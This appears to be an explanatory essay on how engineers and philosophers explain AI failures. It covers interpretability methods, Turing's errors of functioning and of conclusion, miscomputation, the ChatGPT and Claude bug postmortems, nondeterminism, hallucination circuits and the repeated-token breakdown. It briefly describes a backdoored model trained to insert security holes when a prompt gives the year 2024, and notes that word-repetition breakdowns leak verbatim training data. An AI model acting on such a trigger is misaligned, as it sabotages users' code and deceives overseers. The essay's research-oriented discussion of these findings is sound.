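# Mechanistic explanations of AI failures and whether machines can be irrational

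## What it means to explain a machine's failure

AI systems sometimes fail in ways that remind people of a disturbed mind. A chatbot may repeat one phrase for pages, contradict itself within a paragraph, or defend a plainly false date against every correction. Engineers who investigate these failures look for a mechanism, such as a faulty chip, a bug in the software that runs the model, or a computation the model learned in training. Some people think that if engineers find the mechanism, it is no longer right to call the machine irrational. Their reasoning, called the exclusion argument, is that reasons don't apply at all to anything with a complete mechanical explanation, just as they don't apply to a falling stone.

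What it means to explain a machine's failure depends partly on the kind of failure. Alan Turing distinguished mechanical and electrical faults from false statements made by a machine that is working properly. A dead memory chip and a confidently wrong answer do seem to call for different words. The answer also depends on what a mechanistic explanation is and how it differs from an explanation that cites someone's reasons.

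### How a language model produces text

Most of the failures discussed here come from large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. A three-hundred-word answer takes several hundred runs.

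The model's weights, often billions of numbers, fix how it turns input into output, and they normally stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its internal activity (researchers say "activations") consists of the intermediate numbers that it computes for one particular text. Nearly all current language models share a design, the transformer, which arranges this computation in layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describe the computation as a running sum. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms the information at a single position and often supplies stored facts. Both add their output to a shared list of numbers, the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, the stream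 after layer $L$ is

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $h_0$ represents the input, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the outputs of the attention module and the perceptron in layer $k$. Because the parts contribute by addition, researchers can ask how much any one of them added to a given result.

An algorithm, not a person, sets a model's weights. In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and the algorithm adjusts every weight to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting program can continue almost any kind of text, including text by people who were confused or lying. In reward training, which follows, the model's answers are scored. The scores may come from human raters, another model that imitates those raters, or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to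 make high-scoring answers more likely.

Neither stage specifies what computation the model will learn. As Barez and colleagues put it, developers specify how models learn but leave open what they learn. Two models that behave identically in testing may work differently inside, one using a method that also succeeds in new situations and the other using a shortcut that fails in them. A strange output can therefore come from a network whose hardware and software run exactly as specified. This is a learned failure, and the term "malfunction" is best kept for a part or program that does not meet its specification.

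### Parts, activities and organisation

Philosophers of science have a fairly settled idea of what a mechanism is. *Thinking about mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defined it as a set of entities and activities whose organisation produces regular changes. Later writers loosened this definition. In the minimal version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for that phenomenon. This version drops the word "regular", to include mechanisms that work only once, and any requirement that the result serve a function. Both changes matter for explaining failures, which may happen only once and serve no purpose.

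The definition excludes much that passes for explanation. Saying that a powder causes hallucinations because of its hallucinogenic power only redescribes what the powder does, and so does saying that a chatbot invented a citation because it "hallucinates". Correlations are not mechanisms either. Describing parts that could have produced the behaviour is also not enough. Philosophers call this a how-possibly account and distinguish it from one that states, closely enough for the purpose at hand, how the thing actually works. After an incident, engineers can usually think of several how-possibly accounts quickly.

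Researchers can distinguish the real mechanism from a merely plausible one by intervening on the system. Carl Craver, one of the philosophers behind the 2000 definition, proposed a test called mutual manipulability. A part of the system belongs to the mechanism if changing the part's activity changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes the part's activity. Critics object that the test gives at most a sufficient condition, and that it describes the evidence for a mechanism better than it describes what a mechanism is. For diagnosing failures, what matters is the test's use as evidence.

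Mechanisms also come in levels. For example, a neuron's firing is explained by a further mechanism of ion channels. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that no level is uniquely mechanistic and that lower levels are no more real than higher ones. A model's error can be explained in terms of transistors or in terms of what the model's internal activity represents, and both explanations can be mechanistic and correct.

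### Tools for looking inside a network

Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. They have an advantage over brain scientists because they can read and change any number in the network. Their main early difficulty was that single units often respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the internal activity that respond to a recognisable concept. Williams and colleagues warn that "feature" can mean either the internal item, as it does here, or the thing in the world that the item stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

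A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to predict some property of the text or the situation. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. In follow-up work, simple probes predicted almost perfectly whether this hidden behaviour was about to start. Such a correlation shows that the information is present and recoverable, but not whether the model uses it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw a parallel with human vision, where researchers can decode the category of a seen object from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how the person will categorise it.

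Probes find only what researchers choose to look for, while a sparse autoencoder can find features without a list chosen in advance. It is a second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activity from a large set of features, only a few of which may be active at once. Researchers then name each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly. These names, too, rest on correlation, and Barez and colleagues caution that many of the extracted features may play no causal role. The features also vary with the autoencoder's size and training run. A larger set can split a single feature into several finer ones, and a second training run can produce different features from the same model.

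Researchers use attribution graphs to explain a single output in terms of features. For one prompt, they decompose the model's activity into features, often by replacing some of its components with a substitute that is easier to interpret, and calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next token. The resulting graph looks like a causal diagram, but it is an estimate. When researchers use a substitute, the

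graph describes the substitute, so it remains a hypothesis about the original model until someone alters the features in that model and sees the predicted change. Such graphs may also capture only part of the computation, and most methods of this kind explain one token at a time, which makes long episodes of odd behaviour hard to analyse.

Activation patching tests for causation by intervening on the model. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a question about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum. They copy a piece of internal activity from the first run into the second and check whether the answer changes from Rome to Paris. If it does, that piece of activity has a causal effect on the answer. In ablation, a related method, researchers remove the activity and see what goes wrong. In steering, they add or subtract a feature's direction while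 the model runs and observe how its behaviour changes. One well-known direction makes a model more or less likely to refuse a request.

Patching, ablation and steering can show that changing a component changes a model's behaviour, but they don't by themselves establish what job the component does. Hu and colleagues call the first causal relevance and the second causal role. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region stops the song at once because it disturbs other regions downstream, whereas a permanent lesion there causes only a temporary deficit. Similarly, after part of a neural network is ablated, later components can partly compensate, so the measured effect combines the loss of that part with the rest of the network's response. Patching results can also vary with the contrasting prompt and the measure of success. A direction that can steer refusal may not be the only way,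 or the usual way, the model represents refusal. To establish a component's role, researchers have to state in advance what operation it performs and derive from that which other quantities should change and which should not.

Few published explanations of failures meet that standard in full. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls mechanistic interpretability "largely a qualitative science" that relies more on human judgement than on mathematical laws.

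### Explanation by reasons

A mechanistic explanation of a machine's failure omits reasons on principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, inferences and reasons are not mechanisms, even though mechanisms carry them out, because the relation that makes one thing a reason for another is logical and not merely causal.

When people explain an action by reasons, they say what the agent thought counted in its favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* uses Shakespeare's Othello, who kills his wife Desdemona because he falsely believes that she has betrayed him. Her supposed infidelity is his motivating reason, but he has no normative reason, meaning a fact that really does favour the act. A third item, the fact that he believes her unfaithful, explains the killing. Given an explanation of this sort, we can ask whether the agent's reasons supported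 what he did. A description of brain cells or weights does not by itself raise that question. To call someone irrational is to judge them poorly on it, so the word is useful only where explanation by reasons is. Describing irrationality may even require talking about both reasons and causes, since on the American philosopher Donald Davidson's account it arises when one mental state causes another without being a reason for it.

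### Dennett's three stances

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an influential account of how both kinds of explanation can apply to one machine. He imagined a person playing against a chess computer and trying to predict its next move. From the design stance, the player works through the program and assumes that every part does its job. From the physical stance, the player starts from the actual state of the hardware and uses the laws of nature to work out what the machine will print. Dennett thought that the physical stance would succeed in principle but would be pointless labour in practice. The best programs of the day had already become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. The player can instead take the intentional stance, which means working out the most rational move, given the goals and rules of chess and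 the information the computer has, and expecting that move. This treats the information as the computer's beliefs and the goals as its desires. The player makes the same prediction whether or not the computer "really" has beliefs.

Dennett regarded the choice of stance as practical. The same person can, without inconsistency, take the intentional stance when competing against a machine, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it. An advocate of the exclusion argument therefore has to explain why the physical account should displace the intentional one.

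Failure is harder to fit into this scheme. Dennett claimed that we can predict malfunction from the physical stance "alone", except in products designed to break after a certain time. The design stance cannot predict it because that stance assumes that the parts work. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) therefore describes an observer dropping the intentional stance when a system stops behaving rationally, and the design stance when its parts malfunction. The paper also reports the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker's objection that the concept of an artefact's malfunction refers to what its designers or users intended. Her objection does not refute the claim about prediction, since we can still use physics to predict that a wire will melt, but it does show that we cannot determine from physics alone that the melting is a fault.

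When a machine's failure is learned, no part has broken, so a repairman would find nothing to repair. Dennett recognised weaknesses of design as a separate source of failed predictions, but nobody drew up the design of a trained network. Much of interpretability research tries to recover a design after training.

Dennett argued that to treat something as an intentional system is to assume that it is rational. If a system can believe several things and fail to believe what follows from them, then ascribing beliefs to it predicts nothing, because those beliefs rule out no behaviour, however stupid. Real systems do fall short of full rationality. A creature might infer B from "if A then B" and "A" on some subjects and not on others, and an observer could write a separate rule for each subject. But every such rule makes prediction more cumbersome, until the observer has given up the assumption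 of rationality and is working from the design stance. Dennett saw the same shift in how people sometimes deal with the insane, as when an asylum attendant learns a patient's patterns of response and manages them. When a person avows contradictory beliefs, we can discount what he says or credit him with an irrational set of beliefs, but Dennett thought neither position was stable.

On this view, we call a person or a machine "irrational" when the intentional stance begins to fail. Dennett allowed for some error, since we still ascribe beliefs to a mouse after tricking it into a stupid one. He would not say how much error is too much, and wrote that setting a limit would be like adding a rule to chess that makes a game legal if it contains no more than *k* illegal moves.

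## Malfunctions in hardware and software

According to Dennett, we predict malfunctions by taking the physical stance, but a computer whose parts all work can still print something false. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who devised the theoretical model of the modern computer, distinguished malfunctions from false outputs in 1950, while answering the objection that machines cannot make mistakes.

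### Turing's two kinds of error

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought the objection that machines cannot make mistakes rested on a confusion between errors of functioning and errors of conclusion. An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from how it was designed to. Philosophers like to ignore such faults and discuss abstract machines, which are mathematical fictions rather than physical objects. Abstract machines cannot, by definition, make errors of functioning, and in that sense machines never make mistakes.

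An error of conclusion is a false statement that a machine produces. Turing saw no reason why a machine could not make one. It might do nothing but type "0 = 1" repeatedly. A less contrived machine might draw general conclusions from observations, and any method for doing so will sometimes lead to a false conclusion.

Errors of conclusion can arise only when the output has a meaning. A pattern of voltages is neither true nor false until people read it as an equation or an English sentence. Errors of functioning can occur even in machines whose output has no meaning, such as a motor with a burnt-out coil.

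An observer may not be able to tell from a wrong answer alone which kind of error produced it. Turing imagined a computer that tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation. It would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would give it away. He thought a mechanical fault would probably show up as an unsuitable decision about what sort of mistake to make.

Programming mistakes fit the distinction awkwardly. Turing's 1936 paper, which introduced his model of a computer, included instruction tables for a universal machine. Palmeiro (2021), in *What can Philosophy say, in principle, about Computers?*, recounts how the computer scientist Donald Davies found "quite bad programming errors" in the tables and told Turing, who answered furiously that it didn't matter because the thing was right in principle. The machine existed only on paper, so nothing in it could have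 broken, but its instructions were wrong before anyone had read a false statement in its output.

### What counts as computing wrongly

Philosophers use the word miscomputation for cases in which a physical system computes, but computes wrongly. Gualtiero Piccinini, who thinks that any theory of computing machines must explain how this is possible, lists five standards that a computer can fail to meet. *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* (Dewhurst, 2020) gives them as the designer's intentions, the designer's blueprint, the machine as actually built, correct programming and correct use. A machine can meet one standard and fail another. In 1994, for example, a mathematician found that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions slightly wrong because a lookup table on the chip lacked a few entries. The chips followed Intel's blueprint, but the blueprint was not what Intel had intended.

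In *Miscomputation*, Fresco and Primiero (2013) classified miscomputations by the level at which they arise, from a system's design down to its physical parts. They adapted a distinction of Turing's to separate errors of functioning from errors of design. They argued that a computer itself can make only errors of functioning, and attributed design errors to the designer.

Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, describe a program meant to multiply two numbers but written to add them. Every copy adds equally reliably, so none is defective when measured against what the programmer wrote. A screwdriver can be a bad specimen of a good type, but a copy of a program does exactly what its type does unless the hardware fails. They illustrate this with a 2008 update to the online game EVE Online. The update used the name of a file that Windows needed to start, and several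 thousand computers would not start up afterwards. No copy of the update was sound, because the mistake was in the design they all shared.

Dewhurst goes further and denies that even broken hardware miscomputes. On the account he adopts from Piccinini, to compute is to transform digits according to a rule, and the machine's physical structure embodies that rule. No component understands the rule or chooses to obey it. If a fault stops the machine altogether, it isn't computing, so it can't be computing wrongly. If the fault leaves it running, it may compute by a different rule. An AND gate, for example, gives a high voltage only when both inputs are high. If its sensitivity drifts, it may give a high voltage when either input is high, which makes it an OR gate. Dewhurst accepts that the gate is now a malfunctioning component, but he holds that as a computing device it follows its new rule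 perfectly. In the earlier *Mechanistic miscomputation*, he had claimed only that a programmer's mistake cannot make a physically sound machine miscompute.

Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, keeps the idea of miscomputation by separating two questions that Dewhurst's argument treats as one. A system's internal structure determines what it is computing, while what it should be computing depends on something outside it, such as a designer's intentions, an organism's evolutionary history or its role in a larger device. A system miscomputes when it computes one function but should be computing another. Tucker compares this to a child throwing his broccoli across the room when he should be eating it. In a blog post, *Miscomputing Individualistically*, Tucker objects to Piccinini's statement that a miscomputation occurs if the mechanism malfunctions, since a computer with a dead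 battery malfunctions without computing anything.

In *The Challenge of Miscomputation*, Fresco and Oron Shagrir later raised a dilemma for theories on which a system computes by complying with a norm. If the norm is to compute one specific function, a system that deviates from it isn't computing at all. If the norm is merely to compute some function, a system that computes anything complies. Either way, a system can't compute wrongly. Tucker's separation also avoids this dilemma because, on his account, a system doesn't have to satisfy any norm to compute.

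The dispute between Dewhurst and Tucker is narrower than the title of Dewhurst's paper suggests. Dewhurst accepts that a mismatch between what a system does and what it is supposed to do explains what people usually call miscomputation, and he doesn't want to ban the word from ordinary use. He objects that the term groups together faults that need different repairs. Both philosophers place the standard for correct output outside the machine's own structure, so a complete description of the gates and voltages would not show that the output is wrong. Baker made the same point about the melting wire. An engineer who calls a result a malfunction can therefore always be asked what standard the machine is being compared with.

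### One wrong sum, three causes

A small example makes the comparison concrete. A four-bit adder is a circuit that adds two numbers written in binary, column by column from the right. Each column takes one digit from each number, $a_i$ and $b_i$, and a carry $c_i$ from the column before it. It produces a digit of the answer and a new carry:

$$s_i = (a_i + b_i + c_i) \bmod 2, \qquad c_{i+1} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i + b_i + c_i \geq 2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

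Given 6 and 3, the circuit should output 9. Suppose the wire that takes the carry from the second-lowest column to the next is stuck at 0.

| | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Carry in, sound circuit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output, sound circuit (9) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Carry in, stuck wire | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output, stuck wire (5) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

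The twos column still computes a carry of 1, but the carry never reaches the next column, so the circuit outputs 5. If the adder keeps its final carry as a fifth digit, it gives the right answer for 160 of the 256 possible input pairs and an answer that is four too low for the other 96.

A second machine has a flawless circuit, but the programmer typed the instruction for "exclusive or" instead of the one for addition. Exclusive or puts a 1 in each column where the two digits differ and never carries. For 6 and 3, it also gives 0101, which is 5. Further tests would distinguish the two machines, since the broken adder correctly outputs 2 for 1 + 1, while the exclusive-or program outputs 0.

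The third machine is a small neural network trained on sums labelled with the broken adder's outputs. The chips are sound, the training software has no bugs, and training continues until the network reproduces every label. It then outputs 5 for 6 + 3 and agrees with the broken circuit on all 256 sums. No test of outputs could tell the two apart, so an engineer would have to look inside them. Restoring one wire in the circuit corrects all 96 errors, but the network has no such wire, so the remedy is to correct the labels and retrain it.

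The stuck wire is what Turing calls an error of functioning. It also causes an error of conclusion, because we read the output as a number. The other two machines make only errors of conclusion. All three machines miscompute on Tucker's account if somebody intends them to add, but none of them does on Dewhurst's.

The circuit malfunctions when judged by its specification. So does the exclusive-or program, because its specification called for addition, although Floridi and colleagues would say that the programmer failed. In the network's case, no part or program has departed from its specification, but the customer who wanted sums has still received a bad product. A broader definition of malfunction could cover this case. *The malfunction concept in complex systems*, an undergraduate thesis by Švarný (2009), counts as a malfunction any undesired or unpredicted behaviour that limits a system's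 proper functioning, and includes a network that has learned the wrong patterns. But it also includes a man who has absorbed a wicked ideology, and a definition that covers both the man and the stuck wire is too broad to help anyone work out what to repair.

### Failures that companies traced to their own systems

The same question arises at a much larger scale when a chatbot misbehaves. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began giving some users answers that started sensibly but became nonsense. Some answers switched between English and Spanish, and others repeated themselves at length. Users described the program as having a stroke or losing its mind, and the technology site Ars Technica used the word "insane" in quotation marks in its headline.

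OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, briefly explained the failure in its incident report. An optimisation had introduced a bug into the step at which the model chooses the numbers that stand for tokens. The model chose slightly wrong numbers, which produced sequences of words that made no sense. In more technical terms, the company said that its inference kernels had given incorrect results in certain GPU configurations. Kernels are low-level routines that do arithmetic on GPUs, the graphics chips on which most language models run. OpenAI identified the cause and deployed a fix. It did not publish the faulty arithmetic or the share of conversations affected, so outsiders cannot verify its explanation.

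Anthropic gave far more detail in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), published after weeks of complaints that its Claude models had become worse. The company found three separate bugs.

The earliest fault sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which were configured for a forthcoming version that could take in much longer texts. It began on 5 August 2025 and at first affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The routing was also "sticky", so after one request went to a wrong server, the same user's later requests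 were likely to go there too. A minority of users therefore had a much worse experience than the average suggests. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and extended the fix to other companies' cloud platforms over the following two weeks.

The second bug began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. An optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear. Someone who asked a question in English might find Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and programmers saw obvious syntax errors in code. The bug affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change.

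The third bug was the hardest to find. Before the software picks a token, it narrows the choice to the most probable candidates. Some steps of this calculation used 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the chip, had raised others to 32-bit precision. The steps could therefore rank different tokens as the most probable, and sometimes the most probable token was dropped. Anthropic had worked around the symptom in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate routine for finding the top candidates. For some combinations of model and workload, the routine returned completely wrong results. Whether it failed could also depend on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on. The engineers confirmed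 the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5, suspected it in some other models, and replaced the approximate routine with an exact one.

Floridi and colleagues had discussed almost this case in the abstract. They wrote that if the source code is correct and the compiler translates it wrongly, the malfunction belongs to the compiler. A user could not have diagnosed the problem from the conversation, because three overlapping bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic's own tests missed the bugs, partly because the model often recovered well from an isolated wrong token. The best evidence that the company found the real mechanisms is that the symptoms went away when engineers reversed a change or replaced a routine.

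### Silent faults and varying answers

Engineers usually learn of a broken chip because it crashes or reports an error, but in silent data corruption the chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error. During 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, Meta attributed six of 419 unexpected interruptions to silent data corruption, a count that excludes any corruption that went unnoticed.

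Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied how such chips affect a model. They ran the same training on healthy machines and on machines that a cloud provider had removed from service for silent errors. They made both do the arithmetic in the same order, so that any difference had to come from the faults. Most errors in individual calculations were small, but the models trained on faulty machines could still end up with different weights, and in some runs the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts, suddenly jumped.

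This complicates the distinction between a malfunction and a learned failure. If a chip makes an error during training, the training algorithm can build that error into the weights, which the company may later run on sound hardware. If the model then gave a strange answer, every part would be working as specified, even though a faulty chip had affected the weights. The experiment's main evidence concerns weights and training loss, so it shows how hardware errors could lead to strange answers but not how often they do.

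Other variation involves no fault. An operator can switch off the randomness in a language model's choice of tokens, so that the model always picks the most probable one. Identical prompts should then get identical answers, but in practice they often don't. One reason is that computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and if it adds another 0.4 it gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

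In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab (2025) traced the variation to how servers group requests. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and common kernels divide up their sums differently depending on the batch's size. One person's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. The researchers asked a Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers. The answers first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. When the researchers used kernels that add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

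The differences are sometimes more serious. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changed only the number and type of GPUs and the batch size. The accuracy of one reasoning model varied by up to 9%, and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens. One different token near the start of a long chain of reasoning can change everything after it.

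A chatbot asked the same question twice can give incompatible answers because of rounding that stays within the hardware maker's published limits, whereas the same inconsistency in a person might suggest confusion or bad faith. The inconsistency is a malfunction only if the operator's specification requires repeatable answers, and most chatbots have no such requirement.

### Why people withdraw the word "mad"

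People usually stop calling the machine mad after an explanation like OpenAI's or Anthropic's, and with good reason. If the software drops the most probable token from the list, the text no longer follows the probabilities that the model computed. The Thai word in an English answer came from an error made after that computation, so the model did not "conclude" it, even in the thin sense in which Turing's machine concludes that 0 = 1.

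The same weights give an ordinary answer to the same prompt on a working server, so the odd output comes from the faulty server. A bad kernel would garble a recipe as readily as a proof, whatever the subject of the conversation, so there is no point in looking for a thought behind the garbled text. Similarly, when people learn that a stroke caused someone's jumbled speech, they stop arguing with what he seemed to say.

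The explanation persuades them because the mechanism departs from a standard that everyone can state. Being mechanical is not enough, since the ordinary answer from a working server has a mechanical explanation too. The standard is unusually clear for the software that runs a model. The weights act as the specification for the machinery that runs them, so the software should calculate what they yield for the given text, to within rounding. Engineers can check this against a reference run.

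### A machine without a full specification

No document specifies what a trained network's weights should be. Floridi and colleagues describe how a conventional program is made. Someone specifies a purpose, defines a function that would serve it, designs an algorithm, writes the algorithm in a programming language and runs it on a physical machine. An investigator can then ask which step went wrong. A trained network lacks one of these steps, because nobody designs its algorithm. AI companies publish guidelines on how their models should behave, but these are written in ordinary language and don't determine the right answer to every prompt the way the rules of arithmetic determine the answer to 6 + 3.

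Turing proposed building a simple machine and teaching it, and remarked that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer tries to keep a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. He added that learned processes do not produce their results with complete certainty, because otherwise the machine could not unlearn them. On this view, some errors of conclusion are a normal result of teaching a machine, even one with no fault.

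Blame is also harder to assign when a trained network fails. Dewhurst attributes design errors to the designer, manufacturer, programmer or user who made the mistake, rather than to the computer. A trained network's failure can sometimes be traced to a person too, such as whoever supplied the wrong labels for the adder. In other cases, thousands of people each wrote sensible training text, and the failure comes from what the algorithm learned from it. Dewhurst's remarks on psychiatry may offer a better comparison. Following the philosopher Justin Garson, he describes a child who becomes aggressive to cope with an abusive home and later, somewhere safer, is diagnosed with conduct disorder. Nothing in the child need have malfunctioned, because he learned the behaviour in a place where it suited his circumstances and now lives where it doesn't. A network can be in a similar position when its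 users ask for things that its training did not reward.

One could identify a malfunction without a specification, by comparing an artefact with others of its type. Floridi and colleagues say that an artefact dysfunctions if it is less reliable or effective than people can justifiably expect of its type. This test works well for infrastructure faults. If one copy of Claude inserts Thai words and other copies don't, that copy is faulty. The test fails for defects the network has learned, because every copy has the same weights and therefore the same defects.

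They also allow a looser comparison between types of product, in which one type "misfunctions" if it has a harmful side effect that a comparable type avoids. In one of their examples, nobody says that a petrol car misfunctions because it pollutes, as long as no practical alternative exists, but they expect that verdict to change as clean cars become common. By this standard, a chatbot model that invents citations would become a misfunctioning one once rival models stopped doing so, even if it hadn't changed. That may be a reasonable way to judge a product, but it doesn't identify a fault in the machine.

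This leaves two ways to apply the word "malfunction" to what a network has learned. A network cannot malfunction if the standard is whatever training produced, so the one that outputs 5 for 6 + 3 is working correctly. If the standard is instead what people wanted from the network, every false answer is a malfunction, including the errors that Turing thought any method of learning from experience would produce.

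## Failures that come from what a network has learned

Moving a model to a server that works properly does not fix a failure the network has learned. Engineers have to look for the cause in the learned computation and, if they can, in the training that produced it.

Researchers have published detailed explanations for only a few such failures, and the explanations vary considerably in quality. One led to a patch, and another lets researchers predict a failure but reveals little about its cause.

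### Invented facts

Language models often state invented facts as confidently as true ones. Pretraining encourages this, and so do tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance. In ordinary text, the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" almost always come before the name of a sport, so a good predictor names one even if it has no information about anyone called Michael Batkin. When researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku this opening as plain text to continue, it wrote that he plays pickleball. When they asked the same thing as a user would, the model apologised and wrote that it could find no definite record of him. Later training had taught it to decline such questions as an assistant, so an explanation of its invented answers must account for why it sometimes doesn't decline.

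In 2025 the researchers used attribution graphs to trace how the model comes to answer or decline a question. In their account, any message laid out as a user's question activates a group of "can't answer" features, which promote declining, so declining is the default. Features for unfamiliar names, which seem to activate whenever a name appears, further strengthen the "can't answer" features. A famous name, such as Michael Jordan, also activates features for known people and known answers. These suppress both the unfamiliar-name features and the "can't answer" features, so the model answers, in Jordan's case with "Basketball".

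The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they strengthened the known-answer features during the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess, instead of declining to answer. When they weakened the same features during the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

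The model also made a mistake without any interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Asked about a less famous researcher, it declined to answer. Several features for known people and known answers were active for Karpathy's name, though more weakly than for Jordan's. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined. Recognising a person's name usually goes with having some facts about the person, and the model had apparently learned to rely on that connection. In this case it recognised the name but couldn't supply a correct title.

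These experiments show that the features affect the answer, but activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. The researchers also had to change features by much more than their normal level of activity to get interesting effects, and they concluded that they had probably found only part of the mechanism. They chose their published examples from cases in which the method had worked, so we can't infer from one well-explained false citation how many others arise in the same way.

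Other researchers had already used sparse autoencoders to find directions for known and unknown people and things. Steering a chat model along these directions could make it refuse questions about known ones or invent attributes for unknown ones. The researchers had trained the autoencoders on the base model, the version that exists before assistant training, yet the directions also controlled refusal in the chat version. Chat training therefore seems to have repurposed a recognition mechanism that pretraining had already produced.

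Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don’t Know* that such features cannot, in general, be used to detect whether an answer is true, because a model's internal states encode how it recalls knowledge and not whether the result is true. The false citation fits their view, because the model recognised Karpathy's name and a detector that looked for recognition would have passed the answer. The experiments leave open whether any of these features amounts to a belief.

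### Breakdown when repeating one word

Several language models, including ChatGPT and early versions of Meta's Llama, fail at the seemingly simple task of repeating one word over and over. They repeat it for a while and then produce unrelated text. Milad Nasr and colleagues described the problem in 2023 and found that some of this text was copied word for word from the training data, which makes the failure a security risk.

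*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced the breakdown to how these models treat the first token of a text. For each position, an attention module calculates how much information to take from that position and every earlier one. The shares must add up to one, so the module has to put its attention somewhere even when nothing earlier is useful. Models learn to put the surplus on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. The sink appears to help models write fluent text.

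Yona and colleagues found that a model creates the attention sink in two stages. The first attention layer marks the first token as different from the others. In a later layer, a neuron responds to this mark by adding very large values to the token's entry in the residual stream, which attract attention in the layers that follow. In Llama 2, a single neuron perfectly separated first tokens from later ones.

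The trouble starts with how the first layer identifies the first token. Simplified to one attention computation, the layer's output at position $i$ is

$$o_i = W \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} = 1$$

where $v_j$ is the information available at position $j$, $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives it, and $W$ is a fixed table of learned weights. The first token can attend only to itself, so its output is $Wv_1$. Now suppose that the whole text is "poem" repeated. In the first layer, $v_j$ depends only on which token stands at position $j$, because these models use position only to calculate the shares. Every $v_j$ is therefore the same vector $v$, and an average of identical vectors is that vector, however the shares fall. The output is $Wv$ at every position, and the layer cannot distinguish the hundredth "poem" from the first.

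Real prompts begin with an instruction, which weakens the effect at first. If the instruction has $k$ tokens, the word has appeared $n$ times and every token gets equal attention, the instruction's share is $k/(k+n)$. For a ten-token instruction, that is a half after ten repetitions and about 2% after 500. Attention is not really equal, but the scores from which the model calculates it have limits. If they always lie between $-B$ and $B$, the instruction's share is at most

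$$\frac{k}{k + n e^{-2B}}$$

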